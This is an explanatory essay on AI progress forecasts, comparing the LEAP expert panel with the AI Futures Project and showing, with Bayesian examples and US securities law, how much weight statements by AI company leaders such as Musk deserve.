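The largest continuing record is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The panel also has about 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public, and it answers new questions roughly every month.

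Most of LEAP's questions are about 2030 or later, but events have already overtaken several of the answers.

| Question | When asked | Median expert | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath's three easier tiers | 2025 | 75% by 2030 | A model scored 98% on the hardest tier in September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | Late 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
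| Longest time horizon at 80% success | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem or gives substantial help | August–September 2025 | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* says that GPT-5.2's programming score of 33% shows the experts were substantially underestimating progress. The result is less dramatic than it looks because, as a reader commented below the post, the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The best earlier models had solved one each, and three between them. The jump is real, but with so few problems, two lucky solutions would add 13 points to a score.

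The time-horizon forecast was out of date before the survey closed. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts had expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the superforecasters 3.5.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a survey of 277 experts and 58 superforecasters that asked about the seven Millennium Prize problems. A quarter of the experts put the chance of success by 2040 above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

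On 20 November 2026, about 14 months after that survey, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis "working with Claude". The hypothesis concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explains that it had gone unproved since 1859. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs and announced the next day that every step was valid. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem.

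LEAP can't count the question as settled yet. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, must first recognise the solution, as Dan Mayland explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. If AI only helped, five specialists would also have to agree that its contribution was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it. Recognition of the only earlier Millennium solution, to the Poincaré conjecture, took seven years. A similar delay would mean this one is recognised in the early 2030s, too late for the 2030 question but early enough for the 2040 one.

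The forecast of 60% by 2040 therefore looks reasonable, since it was above 50% and the event now seems very likely to count. Because of the two-year wait, a solution can count by the end of 2030 only if someone publishes it by the end of 2028. The median expert gave that a chance of about 20%, allowing for possible delays in recognition, but AI had solved two of the problems by the end of 2026.

Mayland himself gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The biggest influence on his forecast was a remark by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, who said early in 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems, which meant mid-2026. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype, and he thought other panellists had given it too little weight. A rival company found the first solution, only a few months after Hassabis's date.

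Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) is a stricter question, which requires an AI to solve one of the problems on its own and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median date from 17 forecasters was December 2035. Alpöge's work with Claude would not count under this wording, because the AI did not work independently.

### When LEAP expects AGI

In spring 2026 LEAP asked its panel to forecast the arrival of AGI, which it defined as a commercially available AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. AGI would count as having arrived once more than half of the panel's own members agreed that such a system exists.

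The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median date as 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. But these dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups considered 80% likely. Multiplying the experts' probabilities by 0.8 gives a rough overall forecast:

| By the end of | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
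|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On these figures, the experts' overall chance of AGI doesn't reach 50% until about 2057. That date is approximate, because the calculation multiplies medians that may come from different people. The experts also see a one-in-five chance of AGI before 2040, which a headline of "2050" leaves out.

The experts have changed their minds only slightly since the panel began. LEAP's panelists rate how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and farming a 9. Among those who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

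These answers came before both the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and METR's report on Anthropic. The next two surveys, both by the Forecasting Research Institute, gave no new date for AGI. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* dealt with catastrophes and cybercrime. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a survey, closed on 7 July 2026, about what would follow from slow or rapid progress. Even if progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050, which is more than double their recent rate but far less than one might expect if machines could do nearly all mental work.

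### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

LEAP's first survey described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, beats every human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. They used this result to argue that experts expect much slower progress than the heads of AI companies do.

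But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario was the best match, not how likely each scenario was. Suppose one expert is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid. Another sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel will call it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both could answer 23%, though the first sees almost no chance of rapid progress. Critics, including the blogger titotal, pointed this out, and the Forecasting Research Institute changed its wording. *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the project, now carries a note about the revision.

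Critics also objected that the slow scenario was too fast. It included AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents who expected less had no slower option. The institute replies that the question asked only for the best match, so "slow" also covers anything slower. That is true, but it means readers can't tell from the 28% how many experts expect progress to stall. Some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, so people also disagreed about what AI could do at the time.

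The AGI question avoids the first problem because it concerns a definite event, a majority of the panel saying yes. Respondents give the probability of that event and then a date. This question also depends on the panel's future opinion, so the date could be later than AGI itself if panellists are slow to agree that it has arrived.

### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project expects AI to match the best experts decades earlier than LEAP does. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), which tracks well-known forecasters, reports that during 2025 Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both helped write the scenario, moved their dates later, and that in 2026 they moved them earlier. The table gives their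 central dates.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The last row is the most striking. Lifland now expects a superhuman AI researcher about two years or more before the date he gave in August for an Automated Coder, which is easier to build.

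The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April changes. New models had kept up METR's fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one. With a doubling every four months, the second change brings his forecast date forward by about six months (log₂3 × 4 ≈ 6.3), so perhaps a third of his total shift came from his impression of one model.

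In August Lifland and colleagues estimated the date in three ways, using time horizons, programmers' uplift and AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar answers, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the key numbers for each method, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. They also remained very uncertain. Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

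The project also grades *AI 2027* against events. In April it judged that the world was moving about 65% as fast as the scenario, and in August 70% to 90% as fast. The scenario has AI overtake the best programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, AI would reach that point after 35 months, in spring 2028. At 70% to 90%, it would do so after 26 to 33 months, between June 2027 and January 2028.

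By November the project thought that reality was ahead of the scenario on one measure. It interpreted METR's estimate to mean that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, a level that *AI 2027* reaches five months later. The figure covers only how much AI speeds up AI research, so it does not mean that everything in the scenario is five months early.

The project had not expected this either. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of its forecasting model, the most aggressive, had given under a 4% chance of such a large acceleration by November. Lifland and colleagues considered several reasons for the failure but reached no firm conclusion. They then kept only the model's simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and these gave a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. That date deserves little weight, because the model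 had just failed and the method keeps only its most extreme runs. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

The November forecast also depends heavily on METR's report, which the project names as its largest single influence. If METR's low figure of 1.3 is right and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, progress is only 1.24 times as fast as it would be without AI, which would have changed the model's forecast much less.

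FutureSearch found that Amodei, the Metaculus community and the forecaster Peter Wildeford also moved their dates later during 2025, and that everyone it tracks who updated between January and April 2026 moved theirs earlier. They were reacting to the same new models, and often to one another, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. FutureSearch also points out that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next change, since anyone who expects to move a date earlier next month should move it now.

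### Why the two groups are decades apart

LEAP's experts give AGI about a 20% chance by 2039, where AGI must beat a very good professional at 90% of tasks. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project give a 35% to 65% chance before 2028 to top-expert-dominating AI, which must beat the best experts at virtually all tasks. Different definitions can't explain the gap, because the harder target has the earlier date. LEAP also requires that the system be on sale and that most of the panel recognise it, but those conditions could hardly add two decades.

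Part of the gap between the two forecasts may come from their different assumptions about what people will do. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, whereas LEAP's experts have to allow for pauses, regulation and wars. But the experts also expect the technology itself to progress slowly over the next few years.

The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. Going from the 1.5 hours in the survey's introduction to 8 hours takes 2.4 doublings. If that takes until the end of 2030, time horizons double about every 23 months. They doubled every seven months on the trend from 2019 to 2025, and in under four months more recently. The superforecasters' date of 2028 implies a doubling about every 13 months. Both groups therefore expected a sharp slowdown to begin almost at once. The Mythos result came out before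 the survey closed.

The AI Futures Project expects the opposite, because in its model AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. If this feedback loop is as strong as the project thinks, a small difference in today's pace changes the date of AGI by decades. Someone who doubts the loop, or expects a chip shortage to slow it, can accept the same test scores and still forecast AGI in 2050.

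Professional background seems to affect forecasts less than one might expect. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic difference between the forecasts of LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Group size may matter more. The AI Futures Project's few authors can change their minds together within a week of reading one report, while the median forecast of several hundred people moves only when many of them change their minds.

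LEAP's record is a good reason to expect AI to reach the next test scores earlier than its panel predicts, but it is much weaker evidence for a 2027 date. In the 2022 tournament, the forecasters who did best on short-term questions held no consistent view about long-term risks. In the survey about 2025, people who expected human-level AI early did about as well as those who expected it late.

The eight-hour forecast will probably be the first good test of which group is more accurate. Starting from 1.5 hours in April 2026, doubling every seven months would reach eight hours in September 2027, and doubling every 3.6 months would do so in January 2027. If no model has reached eight hours by the end of 2027, the slowdown that LEAP's experts expected will have started.

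## How much weight a leader's statement deserves

Most people hear about AI's future from the heads of AI companies rather than from forecasting panels. A statement from one of these leaders can contain real information and still deserve much less weight than the speaker's position suggests. Some listeners defer to the leaders because they know things that outsiders don't, and others ignore them because they are selling something, but both reactions are too simple.

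### What leaders know

A company's leaders see the results of a new model weeks or months before the public can use it. A few weeks before OpenAI's mathematical results of September and October 2026, for example, Altman changed his mind about how soon superintelligence might come. He had probably seen some of that work already, in which case his remark gave outsiders an early sign of it.

Leaders also have figures that outsiders may never see, such as the forecasts that Anthropic removed from METR's audit. But their advantage is greatest for predictions about the next model or two. Altman might learn from an unreleased model that AI is about to pass some test, but not whether AI will be able to run a hospital in 2030. Insiders can also misjudge their own data. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told investors on 2 November 2026 that it had "in the past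 not identified" a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards.

### What they gain from an early date

Predicting an early date helps a company raise money. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter and had committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing power. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic can afford it only if revenue keeps growing very fast, which investors will find easier to believe if they expect AI to do most jobs soon. The company is also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that existing shareholders plan to sell some of theirs at the same time.

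An early date also helps with recruitment and regulation. A researcher who expects the decisive work to happen within two years has a reason to join now. Governments may act faster too. On 1 September Musk repeated his end-of-2027 date by video to a G20 meeting in North Carolina and predicted that AI chips would be short of at least 15 gigawatts of electricity in 2027, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克：明年底AI通吃数字领域工作 人类将无法与AI竞争软件开发* (2026) ("Musk: AI will take over digital work by the end of next year"). An official who believes the date has a reason to approve power stations quickly.

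Leaders can have these motives and still be sincere. Anthropic's spending commitments are a sign that it believes its forecasts. But a sincere leader can be wrong. People who thought AGI was 50 years away mostly didn't found companies to build it, so those who run such companies tend to be people who always expected it early. They would forecast early dates whether or not those dates were right.

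Many people with no AI company to promote, including most of LEAP's experts, give later dates than company leaders do. That would make sense if commercial motives explained the early dates, but the AI Futures Project, which sells no AI, gives some of the earliest. Its leader, Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. Independent forecasters can still gain attention and donations from a striking forecast. LEAP allows a better comparison, between its members from AI companies and its academics, and the two groups gave much the same forecasts. That is some evidence that working in the industry doesn't distort people's beliefs much, though few of the members from AI companies have to persuade investors.

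Warnings can be more convincing than promises, but only if the speaker gives something up by making them. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* counts more than 90 pages of risks in Anthropic's filing, including "existential risks to humanity". Such warnings help protect a company from lawsuits, and they also make its product sound very powerful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played the danger down. He also concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, so Amodei's appeal for a slower pace has required little sacrifice from the company so far.

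Anthropic risked far more money when it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, and its finance chief said this could cut the year's revenue by billions of dollars, according to Webull's *Anthropic's IPO*. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic is willing to lose money over some of its principles, but not evidence about when AI will match people at every task.

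A company can also have reasons both to overstate and to understate its progress. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that its progress had sped up by "less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version and thought the public one understated the acceleration. Rounding up might have impressed investors, but a factor of 2 would have met a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which gave it a reason to prefer a lower figure.

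Doubters have interests too. Marcus writes a newsletter about AI's failures, and his reputation would suffer if Musk were right. Brooks, who dismissed Musk's forecast about humanoid robots, co-founded Robust.AI, which makes wheeled robots for warehouses. Since disqualifying everyone with an interest would leave hardly any speakers, it is more useful to ask how likely a speaker would be to say the same thing if it were false.

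### How far belief should move

Suppose a listener gives a claim a 20% chance of being true. A company leader would make the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. Out of 100 such claims, 20 are true, and the leader makes 18 of those. The other 80 are false, and the leader makes 48 of those. The chance that a claim the leader makes is true is therefore

18 ÷ (18 + 48) ≈ 27%

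Now suppose that an outside auditor would report the claim as true 60% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. The auditor confirms 12 of the 20 true claims and 8 of the 80 false ones, so the chance rises to

12 ÷ (12 + 8) = 60%

The auditor confirms fewer true claims than the leader does, but rarely confirms a false one. The weight a statement deserves depends on how many times more likely it is if the claim is true than if it is false. That ratio is 1.5 for the leader and 6 for the auditor.

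The same method can be used to weigh a leader's silence or a doubter's statement. All the percentages below are invented, because nobody has measured how often leaders make false claims.

| What happens | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief moves from 20% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader makes the claim | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| The leader declines to make it | 10% | 40% | 6% |
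| The auditor confirms it | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| The auditor looks and doesn't confirm it | 40% | 90% | 10% |
| A habitual doubter rejects it | 80% | 95% | 17% |
| A habitual doubter accepts it | 20% | 5% | 50% |

A leader's statement is most informative when it departs from their usual position. If a leader who normally promotes AI won't commit to a date, that is more informative than if they name one. Ken Griffin's change of mind about AI in finance is likewise more informative than enthusiasm from someone who sells it.

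An audit supports only the claim that the auditor examined. METR's audit of Anthropic, for example, did not cover whether AI will soon do everything. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by mid-July, but even on that question, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards no, according to Zinner.

A leader who repeats a claim adds very little evidence, because someone who has made a claim in public will nearly always make it again, whether it is true or false. For example, if the first statement raises a listener's belief from 20% to 27%, and the chance of a repeat is 98% when the claim is true and 95% when it is false, the second statement raises belief only to 28%. Five statements would raise it to 65% if each counted as much as the first. Two different leaders provide more evidence than one leader speaking twice, but less than two independent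 witnesses, because leaders follow the same trends and read each other's forecasts.

A change of position can be more informative, depending on what the speaker said before. Marcus points out that Altman was saying, 13 months before his September interview, that GPT-5 could do anything a PhD could. Altman's new view would be more striking if he had been more cautious then.

### Statements to investors

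Leaders are less likely to make a false claim if they could be penalised for it. Suppose the risk of a lawsuit cuts the chance that a leader makes a claim from 60% to 20% if it is false, and from 90% to 70% if it is true. Hearing the claim would then raise a reader's belief that it is true from 20% to 47%, instead of to 27%.

Filings with financial regulators create that kind of risk. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had filed an S-1, the registration statement an American company needs before it can first sell shares to the public. Once an S-1 takes effect, investors who buy the shares can sue the company over an important falsehood or misleading omission in it, without proving intent to deceive.

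Anthropic then changed what it told investors about its threshold for AI that roughly doubles the pace of progress. On 2 November it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it published a report on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and concluded that this model did not meet the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The last two statements are compatible because Anthropic's policy applies if the company either observes or expects the doubling.

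The November filing deserves more weight than a remark on a podcast, since Anthropic chose the words under legal risk and revised them twice in about two weeks. But it is hard to hold a company liable for stating an expectation. Under a 2015 Supreme Court decision, *Omnicare*, investors who sue over an opinion generally have to show that the company didn't hold it, that it contained a false fact, or that it was misleading because the company left out facts. As Zinner points out, Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

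The statement is only partly an admission against Anthropic's interest. Mowshowitz concludes that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, so investors who like the plan would welcome the news. The filing is therefore good evidence that Anthropic expects AI to speed up its research a great deal, but weaker evidence that this will happen.

### Forecasts and exaggerations under American law

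Companies whose shares already trade publicly have more freedom to make forecasts. The U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* protects them from private lawsuits over a forecast if they label it as one and add meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without warnings, an investor who sues usually has to prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false or misleading. The law creates no duty to correct a forecast that later looks wrong.

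This protection does not cover statements made in connection with a company's first sale of shares to the public, such as Anthropic's. The law professor Amanda Rose told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the exclusion in practice silences nearly all public forecasts by managers in such sales. Companies have one other defence. According to Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), courts may dismiss a claim if the forecast came with enough specific warnings, and private companies can use this defence too.

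A lawsuit over one of Musk's goals shows how strong these protections are. In 2017 he set a goal of producing 5,000 Tesla cars a week, and investors sued when the company missed it. Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla* (2021) explains that the appeal court ruled that the goal was protected because Tesla had attached warnings, even though factory staff had suggested to Musk that the target was unreasonable.

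Investors also sued over what Musk and Tesla said about self-driving cars between 2019 and 2023. A judge dismissed the case in September 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024) reports that she found most of the statements were protected forecasts, too general to sue over, or not false at the time. Perera (2025), in *9th Circ. Tosses Tesla Investor Suit Over Self-Driving Tech*, reports that the appeal court agreed. Tesla's lawyers had argued that several statements about timelines and safety were "mere puffing", on which no reasonable investor would rely, and according to Electrek the judge accepted this. If the lawyers were right, such statements deserve hardly any weight.

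Exaggerating what AI can do now carries much more legal risk than predicting what it will do. In 2024 the SEC made two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, pay a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. The Federal Trade Commission took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one, and the company paid $193,000. *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a judge allowed parts of a lawsuit over Anthropic's advertising to proceed in November 2026. Anthropic had promised subscribers "5x or 20x more usage", which a court can check against what they received. Predictions are less risky because nobody could check in August 2026, for example, whether AI would do anything digital by the end of 2027.

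### Public bets

A bet makes a forecast costly without involving a court, and its odds show how confident the speaker has to be. A bet is worth taking, on average, only if the chance of winning is higher than

own stake ÷ (own stake + other side's stake)

At the end of 2024 Marcus and Brundage turned their ten challenges into a bet. Brundage agreed to give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if AI met fewer than eight of them by the end of 2027, and Marcus agreed to give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if it met eight or more. Brundage therefore had to be more than 91% sure of winning for the bet to make financial sense, although he may also have valued the publicity.

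A bet is good evidence of what a leader believes only if losing it would hurt. Ingham calls Musk a trillionaire, so the million dollars that Marcus offered to bet him would be at most about a millionth of his wealth, like 10 cents to someone with $100,000. Musk's failure to answer is therefore only weak evidence that he doubts his own forecast. Marcus also got attention from making the offer, which cost him nothing.

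### Musk's August statement, step by step

These considerations lead to six questions, which work for any leader's forecast. Here they are for Musk's post of 31 August 2026.

1. What exactly did he claim? He set a deadline of the end of 2027 for "anything digital" but gave no human comparison group, probability or conditions. His talk the next day made one part clearer. He said that AI could reach the level of Stockfish in programming as early as 2027. Stockfish is a chess program that reliably beats the best human players, so in programming, at least, he seems to mean better than everyone. The electricity shortage he predicted for 2027 could also delay AI, but the post doesn't mention it.

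2. What could he know that outsiders don't? He can see unreleased models and plans at xAI. But xAI's public models trail the best from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so he probably has less useful private evidence than Altman or Amodei. No model that existed in August could have shown him that AI would master every digital task within 16 months.

3. Would he have said it if it were false? Very probably. He made a similar forecast in 2024, and its deadline passed without success. He also had a financial motive. SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, sold its first public shares at $135 each in June. They rose above $211 within four days but were trading below $135 by late July, according to Webull. Marcus accuses Musk of making predictions that push up the prices of his shares. The timing doesn't prove this, but someone with Musk's habits and interests might make such a claim 95% of the time if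 it were true and 90% if it were false. In that case, the post raises a 20% belief only to 21%.

4. Did he add anything new later? His talk on 1 September clarified the claim about programming, but he offered no new evidence for the date. When he extended the forecast to "all fields" later that month, he made a bolder claim without making the first one more likely.

5. What would he lose by being wrong? Very little, to judge by his earlier misses. The post was not part of a financial filing, and it was about AI in general, not the plans of one of his companies. Even if a court treated it as a company forecast, an investor would probably have to prove that Musk knew it was false. SpaceX's terms also ban class actions and send disputes to arbitration and a Texas business court, though Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* reports that lawyers expect challenges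 to this arrangement.

6. Has anyone independent checked it? METR's audit supports the view that AI is improving quickly, but it covered a different company and a much narrower range of work. An auditor could examine xAI's unreleased models in the same way, though even that would not settle what AI will be able to do at the end of 2027.

The post should therefore barely change a reader's estimate. Someone who gave the claim a 5% chance before reading it should still give it about 5%, and someone who gave it 50% should now give it about 51%. Musk could give people much more reason to change their minds by publishing a list of digital tasks, naming independent judges and betting enough money that losing it would matter to him.
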